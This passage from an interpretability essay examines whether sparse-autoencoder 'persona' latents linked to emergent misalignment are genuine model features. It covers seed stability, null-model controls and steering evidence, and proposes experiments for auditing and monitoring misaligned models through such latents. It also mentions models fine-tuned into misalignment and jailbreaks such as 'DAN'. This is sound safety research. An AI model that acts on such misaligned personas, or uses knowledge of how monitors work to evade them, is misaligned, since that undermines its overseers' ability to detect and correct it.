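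| | Gleeful sadist (60°) | Snob (180°) | Tyrant (300°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menacing (0°) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Mocking (120°) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Pompous (240°) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best match for every latent is 0.5, so all three fail the threshold of 0.7 and count as lost. But both dictionaries can rebuild any point in the plane exactly, with at most two active latents. The point $(1, 0)$ is one unit of "menacing" in the first dictionary, and one unit each of "gleeful sadist" and "tyrant" in the second:

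$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) = (1, 0)$$

The threshold can also pass latents whose directions are arbitrary. If the second seed had turned the vectors by only 40 degrees, every best match would be 0.77 and all three latents would count as found again, even though their directions are no better than any others in the plane.

The synthetic data mentioned earlier contained such a plane, which held 20 of the 100 known features. Those 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 returned almost every time.

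The GPT-2 result is less clear-cut than the example. The unstable latents occupy a "lower-rank" region, but by the paper's measure that region still has roughly 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of any vector's squared length on average, so some agreement between seeds is inevitable. The result shows that unstable latents aren't scattered at random, but not that they lie in a subspace as small as the four-dimensional persona subspace that Nadaf found.

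### Concepts with several dimensions

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that we should expect seed dependence if concepts have several dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and colours lie on a curved surface. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changes the model's predictions gradually.

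An SAE can *capture* such a shape with a small fixed group of latents that are active together and span the space around the shape, or *tile* it with latents that each cover one stretch. There are many equally good ways to choose the group or place the tiles, so runs with different seeds may well produce different latents.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and mostly found a mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*. The SAEs spread each shape over many more latents than it has dimensions, and these latents overlapped a lot. For calendar years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit, activating on every tenth year.

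This complicates the search for related persona latents. Researchers often group latents by the similarity of their decoder vectors, but "menacing" and "mocking" in the example have a similarity of −0.5, even though they describe the same plane. In Llama, decoder similarity failed to group the latents for colours, days and temperature correctly, while measures of which latents are active together did much better. One such measure also found a group related to political bias, which is fairly close to a character trait. OpenAI's ten misalignment latents have unusually similar decoder vectors, but there may be related latents whose vectors point in other directions.

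Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation of seed dependence, but their main experiments don't compare seeds. The explanation also fits only some of the unstable latents in GPT-2. It's easy to imagine characters lying on a plane, but harder to see what continuous quantity connects words starting with "Tor" to words starting with "Tro".

### When theory guarantees one answer

Mathematicians call a decomposition *identifiable* if the data allow only one answer. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study when this holds for features in a neural network trained to classify. Their condition uses the *spark* of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its vectors that can cancel out when added in some proportion. If at most $k$ features are active at once, the condition is

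$$\text{spark} > 2k$$

If two different sets of $k$ active features produced the same activation, subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ feature vectors that adds up to zero. A spark above $2k$ rules that out, so each activation has only one description with $k$ active features.

The three directions in the plane add up to zero, and no two of them cancel, so their spark is 3. If only one character is ever active at a time, $2k$ is 2 and the condition holds. The activations then lie on three rays, and the turned dictionary could not describe them with one latent each. If two characters can be active together, $2k$ is 4 and the condition fails. The activations fill the plane, and both dictionaries fit. (The condition ignores the fact that SAE latents can't be negative, so it asks for more than an SAE strictly needs, but non-negative values don't rescue this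 example.)

That condition tells us when a known dictionary gives one description, but it is harder to establish when two seeds must find the same dictionary. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem showing that they must, apart from the order and length of the vectors, if both dictionaries meet the spark condition and perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples using $k$ latents per example. For Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, with 16,384 latents and 64 active, the theorem's set would contain more than $10^{360}$ examples. Real SAEs also never reconstruct perfectly. Dictionaries could still agree without meeting these conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

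The evidence that some directions are privileged is better than the theory. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares SAEs trained on different texts, which should be a harder test than changing the seed. Between 26% and 59% of their latents matched, even though one comparison was between sources built from Wikipedia and sources that were not. The median for principal components was 1%. Purely arbitrary directions would not match so often across different data. However, the study used embedding models, and nobody knows whether persona latents would also match.

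### Making dictionaries more repeatable

The simplest remedy is to change how the SAE enforces sparsity. In GPT-2, 0.3% of latents were unstable in an SAE with the older sparsity penalty, compared with about 10% in a TopK SAE at the same sparsity, though the older method's reconstructions were worse. The example of the plane suggests one possible reason. A TopK SAE that allows two active latents can describe $(1, 0)$ equally well with either dictionary, but the older penalty is 1 with the first dictionary and 2 with the second. If characters cluster around "menacing", "mocking" and "pompous", the penalty favours the dictionary whose directions point at those clusters.

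*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, or very close to one. In practice, the method first reduces the data to 32,000 typical points and builds every decoder vector from those. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched latents from different seeds rose from 0.54 with TopK to 0.93 with this method, with almost the same reconstruction error.

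Some of that gain may come from removing the randomness. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, each decoder vector begins as one of the typical points, so runs that share those points also share a starting dictionary. Always using the same seed would also give perfect repeatability, but it wouldn't provide any evidence about the model. Fel and colleagues' other tests are more convincing. The researchers made collages of known objects and checked whether each object got its own latent. Archetypal SAEs identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with about 82% for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstructions with archetypal SAEs on text.

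*FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead changes the training text, by training the SAE on what the model writes when given only the marker that begins a text. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, this improves stability across seeds. The method might not suit persona research, since a model writing freely may rarely produce the jailbreaks on which the toxic persona latent is most active.

Gerasimov and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Sophie Wang and others that puts latents in a fixed order. The method trains progressively longer stretches of the list, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation. This is similar to the nested dictionaries described earlier. It improves consistency across runs because swapping two latents can now worsen the reconstruction.

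One approach is to pool latents from several SAEs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the original and had fewer unstable latents. But some of the chosen latents became less repeatable during that training, so the less stable directions seem to be useful for reconstruction. Discarding every latent that seldom reappears could also remove the latents for rare characters that an auditor most wants to find.

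### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues dispute that SAE latents are unavoidably unstable, and they want researchers to report consistency whenever they publish an SAE. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. They reached about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, after choosing the settings that gave the highest score.

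An average score of 0.80 could come from many fairly good matches or from a mixture of perfect and very poor ones, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents return. The score also ignores sign, which is a mistake for SAEs because their latents can only add their decoder vectors. In the plane, each turned vector is the exact opposite of an old one, so this measure would give the two dictionaries a perfect 1.0. Such exact opposites are probably rare in a large dictionary, and the effect on the 0.80 may be small.

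Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the older penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Fel and colleagues found the reverse. Choosing each method's best settings may explain some of this disagreement. Latents that rarely activate may also contribute, since they were common in Song and colleagues' version of the older SAE and lowered its average consistency. Any standard would have to specify such choices, or laboratories could get quite different scores for similar dictionaries.

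I still think the proposal is right for persona features. A company that plans to use one latent to monitor a model should at least know whether a second run would produce that latent again.

### What to expect of persona latents

Persona latents are broad in meaning, which suggests that they would return if the decomposition were repeated. In GPT-2, the unstable latents were mostly about spelling, and the stable ones included a latent for characters in stories. But persona latents are also rarely active, which suggests that they would not return.

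Rarity is a bad sign. Song and colleagues sorted matched latents by how often they were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 0.96 |

The average latent in OpenAI's dictionary is active about 30 times per million tokens, which would put it in the second row. This comparison is rough because Pythia's dictionary had only 16,384 latents, and a much larger dictionary has more room for rare features.

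Experiments on synthetic data suggest why rare features return less reliably. SAEs assigned disproportionately many latents to common groups of features, so a group ten times as common as another got about 25 times as many. Features in rare groups had to share latents, in combinations that varied with the seed. If GPT-4o represents many kinds of villain, the most common kinds should return most reliably, though an auditor may care more about an uncommon one.

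Whether the same features return also depends on how crowded the region is. If the toxic and sarcastic latents divide up one small space, they could behave like the three directions in the plane, even if that space is important to the model.

### Repeating a persona search with new seeds

None of the persona searches described so far retrained the SAE with only the seed changed. Arditi and Chen used three seeds for the fine-tuning, and when they retrained their Llama SAE, they also changed its training text.

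The missing experiment is feasible with Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers would train ten SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only the seed, and fine-tune one copy of Llama on bad medical advice. In each SAE, they would then rank latents by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, steer with the top candidates and keep the best ten. It's important to repeat the whole search in each SAE, because looking only for the nearest matches to one SAE's latents would miss a persona that returned in a different form.

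Ten seeds are enough to separate reliable latents from ordinary ones. A latent that returns 95% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing in all nine other dictionaries, while one that returns 75% of the time has only an 8% chance.

The researchers should compare the chosen latents' decoder vectors, the texts that activate those latents, and the subspace that each set of ten latents spans. As a control, they should repeat the comparisons with random latents that are active as often as the chosen ones.

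| What returns in the new dictionaries | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A latent with nearly the same direction, active on the same texts | The model and data single out this direction, at least for a dictionary of this size |
| Different latents that span the same small subspace, much more closely than the controls do | The subspace is real, and the seed decides how the SAE divides it |
| Latents that cause misalignment but share neither directions nor a subspace | Many unrelated directions can produce a villain, so success at steering says little about units |
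| Persona latents in some dictionaries and none in others | One dictionary is not enough for an audit, whatever the model contains |

The top row would still not show whether the latent's boundary depends on dictionary size, since all ten SAEs would be the same size. For the second row, researchers would also need to remove each subspace from the misaligned model and check whether misalignment falls by the same amount every time.

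A mixed result seems quite likely to me. The "evil persona" latent might return in every dictionary, while the latents for sarcasm and satire differ from one dictionary to the next. An auditor could then monitor the "evil persona" latent on its own, but for sarcasm and satire would have to measure the total activity in the region their latents share.

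## Would the method find features where there are none?

A latent that appears with every random seed could still be an artifact of the method. If SAE training produces interpretable latents from almost any activations, it will produce them with every seed, even in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can test this by running the method on a null model, a system that lacks the structure being tested for.

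A readable label is evidence that a latent matches a learned feature only if latents that don't match one get readable labels less often. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a latent matches a learned feature. If 90% of latents that match one get readable labels, but only 10% of the others do, a readable label raises the odds to 9 to 1. If 85% of the others do, it raises the odds only to $0.9/0.85$, or about 1.06 to 1. The analyst needs a null model to estimate how often latents that don't match a learned feature get readable labels.

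### The dead salmon

The best-known null model in neuroscience comes from *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A common analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond.

A typical brain scan has 130,000 voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures separately. If an analyst accepts any voxel whose response would occur by chance one time in 1,000, about 130 voxels will pass in a brain with no activity. The salmon's active spots disappeared when the researchers corrected for such chance results, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*.

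A search through 2.1 million latents has the same problem. With the same threshold, about 2,100 latents could seem to rise after fine-tuning by chance alone, more than twice as many as Wang and colleagues tested by steering. (The real number would be smaller, since most latents are silent on any short list of prompts.)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is mainly about errors that this correction doesn't remove. In one experiment, it trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But probes also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the trained model's results weren't statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors go with negative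 reviews.

The paper proposes a simple test. Researchers run the whole method on $B$ null models, score each result, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the real score}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

What a comparison can show depends on the null model. To study how Pythia 160M represents geography, the paper kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did better. Training the layers therefore added some geographical structure, but much of it was already in the word vectors. If the paper had compared the trained model only with guessing, all of that structure would have appeared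 to come from the layers.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues applied this kind of control to SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in several ways. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread. In another, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the weights from before training. They also ran the trained model with each input token's vector replaced by fresh noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

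They trained TopK SAEs on each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described what activated each latent, and a model then used that description to judge whether the words highlighted in a text had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

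The scores did differ in small models, where the random networks' latents were less readable. Bricken and colleagues had found the same in a one-layer model. Persona searches use much larger models, where readability is a weaker test.

The clearest difference was in how many different tokens activate a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation on its strongest examples. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random networks, which fits the random networks' simple, word-level latents.

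High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the noise control had it too. Only the trained models did well on both measures.

| Source of the activations | Descriptions predict activity | Activity spread over many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes | Yes, especially in later layers |
| Random weights | Yes, often about as well | No |
| Trained model with noise as input | No | Yes |

Latent #10 seems to belong in the first row, because its label predicts its activity on new jailbreaks and that activity doesn't depend on particular offensive words.

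Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the readable latents in random networks. The first is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics. If $z$ is a sparse list of what is present and the input is $x = Dz$, then multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ has not, so an SAE can still recover it. The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues fed plain noise into a small random network, an SAE could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real structure. Their toy models give some support to both explanations but don't show which matters more in transformers.

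They showed that you can't tell from an average readability score whether an SAE has found anything extra in a trained model, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

### Partly random SAEs

One can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, they fixed the decoder vectors at random directions and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder's directions, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each latent became active and what it then added to the reconstruction.

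The table compares these versions at 160 active latents per token. The editing test swaps latents to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

| SAE | Variation explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | About 0.6 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

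The soft-frozen SAE nearly matched the fully trained one, and its latents were almost as readable, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. But it is less random than it sounds. A decoder vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the vector can reach a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE therefore had plenty of room to learn. Its encoder, which decides which texts activate a latent, was also free to learn, so it isn't surprising that the labels stayed readable.

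The fully frozen versions are better null models. They reconstructed activations clearly worse, but about 30% of the latents with random encoder directions still scored above 0.7 for readability. Another test used the single best latent to recognise a concept such as sentiment, and an SAE with random decoder vectors and the fully trained one both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Many more such matches could occur in a dictionary of 2.1 million.

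They also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three SAE types recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The dictionary for GPT-4o is a TopK SAE, which is reassuring, but persona latents are rare. The ranking of SAE types also may not carry over to real models, because Matryoshka SAEs were among the three that failed here but did best on the *SynthSAEBench* data described earlier.

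### False oscillations and the Donkey Kong transistor

In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA can create a pattern that isn't in the data. When data are merely smooth, their principal components look like oscillations. Dyer and Kording (2023) comment in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that "what feels intuitive and simple can often mislead".

A small case shows how this happens. Take a series of independent random numbers and replace each with the average of itself and the next. Neighbouring values now have a correlation of 0.5, and values further apart have none. For many recordings of five such values, the first three principal components are proportional to:

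| Component | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 37% |
| Second | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 30% |
| Third | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 20% |

These are exact sine waves of increasing frequency, although nothing in the data oscillates. They come entirely from the similarity between neighbours.

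Something similar could happen with characters. If roles differed gradually in only one respect, from ghosts to consultants, PCA could still return another component that separates both ends from the middle, and an analyst could probably label it. A suitable null would be artificial data in which similarity changes just as gradually but the roles differ in no other way.

A method can also mislead even when what it finds is true. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely. The simulation covered all 3,510 transistors, and the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall served as the chip's "behaviours".

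Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and one game can need a circuit that the other two don't use while starting. A researcher might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stopped only that game, but a fourth game might need it too.

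They also found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some nerve cells respond to brightness. The five transistors they show are not directly involved in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording think the link probably comes from differences between stages of a game.

The chip's real units are circuits such as adders and registers, which do the same job in every program. Testing more programs exposes the mistake of treating a transistor as specific to Donkey Kong. Statistical correction would not have revealed it, because removing the transistor does stop the game. Similarly, a latent whose removal stops villainous answers might represent something as general as giving orders, which is necessary for the villain's answers but not for answering the researchers' other test prompts.

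Jonas and Kording also decomposed the activity of all the transistors into six components. Some closely tracked the chip's clock, and one tracked the signal for reading and writing memory. The decomposition therefore found real signals in the chip, but it did not show how the chip computes.

### The music component

A decomposition of brain scans gives a more encouraging example. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, played 165 everyday sounds to ten people and measured responses in 11,065 voxels. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, so cells that respond to music may share a voxel with cells that respond to something else. The researchers therefore described every voxel as a mixture of a few components:

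$$\underset{165 \times 11{,}065}{\text{responses}} \approx \underset{165 \times 6}{R} \times \underset{6 \times 11{,}065}{W}$$

$R$ gives each component's response to each sound, and $W$ gives its weight in each voxel. As with an SAE, the data alone don't determine $R$ and $W$, because $RW = (RA)(A^{-1}W)$ for any invertible matrix $A$. To choose among the possible solutions, the researchers looked for components whose weights had a distribution as far as possible from a bell curve, since mixing independent sources tends to produce bell curves.

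One of the six components responded to music. Of the 30 sounds that activated it most, 28 were music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone. The method used no information about what the sounds were or where the voxels were located. The component also responded less when the researchers reordered short segments of the music. But individual voxels showed only weak selectivity for music, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the decomposition had created the component's selectivity.

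*A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with recordings from inside the skulls of 15 patients. A new decomposition of responses from 272 electrodes again produced a component that responded to music, though it also responded somewhat to speech. This support is weaker than it may seem, because the study used the same 165 sounds as the earlier one and involved many of the same researchers, and decomposition could produce the same error in both studies.

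The single electrodes are much better evidence, because reading them requires no decomposition. The researchers used part of the data to choose electrodes that responded selectively to music, then tested them on the rest. They found 11 in four patients, and all 11 passed the test. Because the test used separate data, chance noise in the first part could not have produced the result.

They also ruled out a simpler explanation, that the electrodes responded to the pitches and rhythms common in music. They made synthetic sounds that matched natural ones in frequency and in how quickly the sound changed, but lacked their larger structure. The electrodes responded much less to the synthetic versions of music. Because each electrode records many cells together, this confirms that a population of cells prefers music, but doesn't show that any single cell does.

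The 2022 recordings also revealed a component for singing, which the 2015 analysis had missed. When the researchers excluded the three patients with song-selective electrodes, their automatic decomposition no longer found this component, but they could still find it by searching for it directly. Similarly, a character missing from an SAE's dictionary may still be present in the model.

For persona latents, researchers could use neurons in place of the electrodes. They would use half of their texts to select neurons that respond to villains and the other half to test those neurons. Matched texts would contain the same hostile words without a villain speaking, such as a police report that quotes the threats.

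### A null for persona searches

The search that found latent #10 ranked latents and then steered with the top 1,000, and either step alone could produce an apparent persona feature. If just 1% of latents unrelated to characters caused misalignment when steered, that would be enough to fill a list of ten. The true rate is probably lower, since Vetter and colleagues' random latents almost never caused misalignment. A proper null therefore has to repeat the whole search, including the selection.

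A random network can test only part of it. Its output is gibberish, so steering can't make its answers villainous, but researchers can still train an SAE on it and examine the latents. They could keep the trained word vectors, find the latent that best separates persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks on half the prompts, and score it on the rest. Latent #10 made the right choice 93% of the time on this comparison. A random network's latent might do fairly well too, because persona jailbreaks share many words and phrases, such as "DAN". The test would be strict because the random network's latent would be chosen for its ability to separate jailbreaks, while Wang and colleagues did not choose #10 that way. If the random network's best latent still did far worse than #10, word patterns alone could not explain the label's success.

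A benign fine-tune tests whether bad advice makes persona latents more active or whether any extra training does. Researchers would train the model on correct answers to the same questions, then rank, steer with and select latents exactly as before. Finding a villain feature in the benign model would show that the search can find one whether or not fine-tuning has made the model more villainous. The feature could still be real, because the benign model still contains any villain feature learned in pre-training.

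Shuffling the labels controls for chance in the ranking. The simplest version randomly swaps "before" and "after" for each of the 44 test prompts, recalculates every latent's average rise, and records the largest. This is repeated many times, and a real rise counts only if it exceeds the largest shuffled rise in at least 95% of the shuffles. The test accounts for the size of the dictionary because each recorded rise is the largest among all 2.1 million latents.

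Researchers can also pool the good and bad training answers, divide them at random into two sets, and fine-tune one model on each. Both models might become misaligned, since a minority of bad answers can be enough. But the difference between the models would come from chance, so the latents that rank highest by that difference would not reflect a real change in character.

The published persona studies ran parts of these controls. Wang and colleagues compared latent #10 in misaligned models with latent #10 in models trained on correct answers, but only after selecting it. Arditi and Chen also checked their chosen latents against a benign fine-tune, and Vetter and colleagues included that comparison in their ranking. Nadaf used random, topic and style subspaces as controls. None appears to have repeated a full persona search on a random network, a benign fine-tune or shuffled labels.

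Llama 3.1 8B is small enough for the full test with shuffled training data. Researchers would train 20 pairs of models and list the 200 latents that differ most within each pair. Vetter and colleagues chose which latents to steer by reading their descriptions, which favours latents whose descriptions sound villainous. Whoever reads the lists should therefore not know which ones come from shuffled data. In the real search, Vetter and colleagues tested 33 latents in Llama, and 4 caused misalignment. If shuffled searches usually found as many, the steering effects would still be real, but there would be little reason to think that fine-tuning had singled those latents out.

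## Does steering show that the model uses the feature?

Adding a direction to a model's activations can make the model act like a villain, even if that direction has very little effect when the model runs normally. "This latent controls misalignment" can mean that increasing the latent's activation produces misaligned answers, that removing the latent stops them, or that the model relies on the latent at its normal strength. Reliance is by far the hardest of these to test, and most of the evidence on persona features doesn't test it.

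### Switching a villain on and off

Suppose a model's later layers add up hostility from many directions, and the model produces villainous answers whenever the total exceeds 5. The total is 1 in the original model. Fine-tuning raises it to 8, and a "villain" latent contributes 2 of those 8 units.

| Model and intervention | Total hostility | Villainous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | No |
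| Original model, add 10 units of the latent | 11 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model | 8 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model, subtract 10 units | −2 | No |
| Fine-tuned model, remove the latent's own 2 units | 6 | Yes |

Steering appears to work in both models here, turning the villain persona on in one and off in the other, even though the fine-tuned model would be just as villainous without the latent. Subtracting 10 units from a latent with a value of 2 leaves it at -8, which pushes the model in the opposite direction instead of just removing the latent's effect.

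OpenAI's results for latent #10 are mostly of this on-and-off kind. Arditi and Chen came closer to testing whether the model relies on the latents they found. They ablated all ten, which reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

### Asking 442,368 neurons who they are

Steering can produce a character fairly easily. Joshua Fonseca Rivera pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in the open model Qwen3-8B, first up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time (*What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, Neuron Persona Library, October 2026). Without a push, the model answers that it is Qwen, a language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. Pushing neuron 271 in layer 7 up makes it answer, "I am a smallpox virus." In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 3.9%), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

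Each push adds the neuron's output vector $o_n$ to the residual stream $h$ after the neuron's layer, rescaled to a set length:

$$h \leftarrow h \pm \alpha\, r\, \frac{o_n}{\lVert o_n \rVert}$$

Here $r$ is the median length of the residual stream over the prompt's tokens, excluding the first. The strength $\alpha$ starts at 1.25. If the reply is incoherent, the experiment repeats the run at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and keeps the coherent reply produced at the highest strength.

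These pushes are very large. If the added vector is at right angles to the residual stream, a strength of 1.25 turns the activation by 51 degrees, and the push makes up 61% of the resulting activation's squared length. Even the weakest push turns the activation by 27 degrees. OpenAI first screened its latents with pushes 0.4 times the typical activation size, which turn it by about 22 degrees.

The replies come from between 17,110 and 34,220 different neurons, depending on how many produced a character in both directions. Qwen is unlikely to have a dedicated unit for being a smallpox virus. More likely, the neuron pushes the model towards a disease, and the question "Who are you?" leads the model to present whatever concept is active as its identity. Even if 1,000 neurons were dedicated to characters, and each produced its character when pushed, they would account for less than 3% of these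 replies. Producing a character by steering a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is a persona unit.

On the other hand, about 96% of the pushes did not give the model a new identity, despite their size. Another 35,074 replies were merely off topic. So a large push isn't enough to produce a character, and its direction matters. The library doesn't include pushes of the same length in random directions, which would show how much direction matters. If random pushes also produced characters 4% of the time, the neurons' own directions would be irrelevant.

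The effects of steering are moderately repeatable. Under strong steering, about a third of replies change when the same prompt runs in a different batch, even though changing the batch should alter only tiny rounding errors. Of 580 clear personas rerun in three batch layouts, 536 (92%) reappeared. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels.

The single prompt is a bigger limitation. A model that claims to be a pirate in reply to one prompt may still give ordinary advice about a mortgage, whereas OpenAI's team had to find misaligned answers across 44 varied prompts. In *Who does Talkie say it is when you change one neuron?*, Breen ran a smaller version on Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and tried two other prompts on selected neurons. Talkie normally answers as a person of its time, so counting personas in its replies doesn't measure the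 effect of steering. Breen also warns that strong steering can push neurons beyond the range they naturally reach, and treats a surprising reply as something to investigate further.

### SAE latents against simpler directions

If many directions can produce a character, successful steering is evidence for SAE latents only if they steer better than the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents, so this choice should have favoured the SAEs.

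A judge model gave each steered answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer about the concept that ignores the instruction gets zero.

The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. A detection score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

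| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.62 |
| One direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen as the best detector | 0.92 | 0.16 |
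| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The probe was among the best at detecting concepts but one of the worst at steering. Choosing an SAE feature that was a better detector didn't improve steering either. Activity that reveals a concept evidently doesn't always produce it, so good detection can't replace a causal test.

The trained direction steered more than three times as well as the SAE latents. It steers well because Wu and colleagues trained it to steer, on 144 examples per concept, so its performance is not a good reason to think it is the model's real unit. The same reasoning applies to latents chosen for their performance in a steering screen.

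The SAEs' poor scores may partly reflect poor labels. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words rather than abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled latents in Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They looked for latents whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches from each site, and chose a steering strength for each latent. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but worse than prompting.

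Their method also scored how strongly each latent affects the output, but leaving that score out made little difference. So latents they had selected for activating on a topic also tended to produce that topic. This is better evidence than a steering screen, because they had not chosen the latents by steering success. However, they kept only the closest matches, and a topic is simpler than a character.

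Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage", but also argue that successful steering confirms a latent's true label. Successful steering confirms only what the direction can make the model write, as the earlier two-number model illustrates.

### BLOCK-EM

Researchers can also test whether a model can become misaligned without strengthening a set of latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on bad financial advice, then took the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. They steered with each one, looking for latents that caused misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the misaligned one. They adjusted the steering strengths so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected 20 latents. Because they chose these latents for their effects, they may not all be personas.

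They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a latent $k$ that rises during misalignment, the penalty on each token is

$$\lambda\, \text{ReLU}\left(z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}}\right)^2$$

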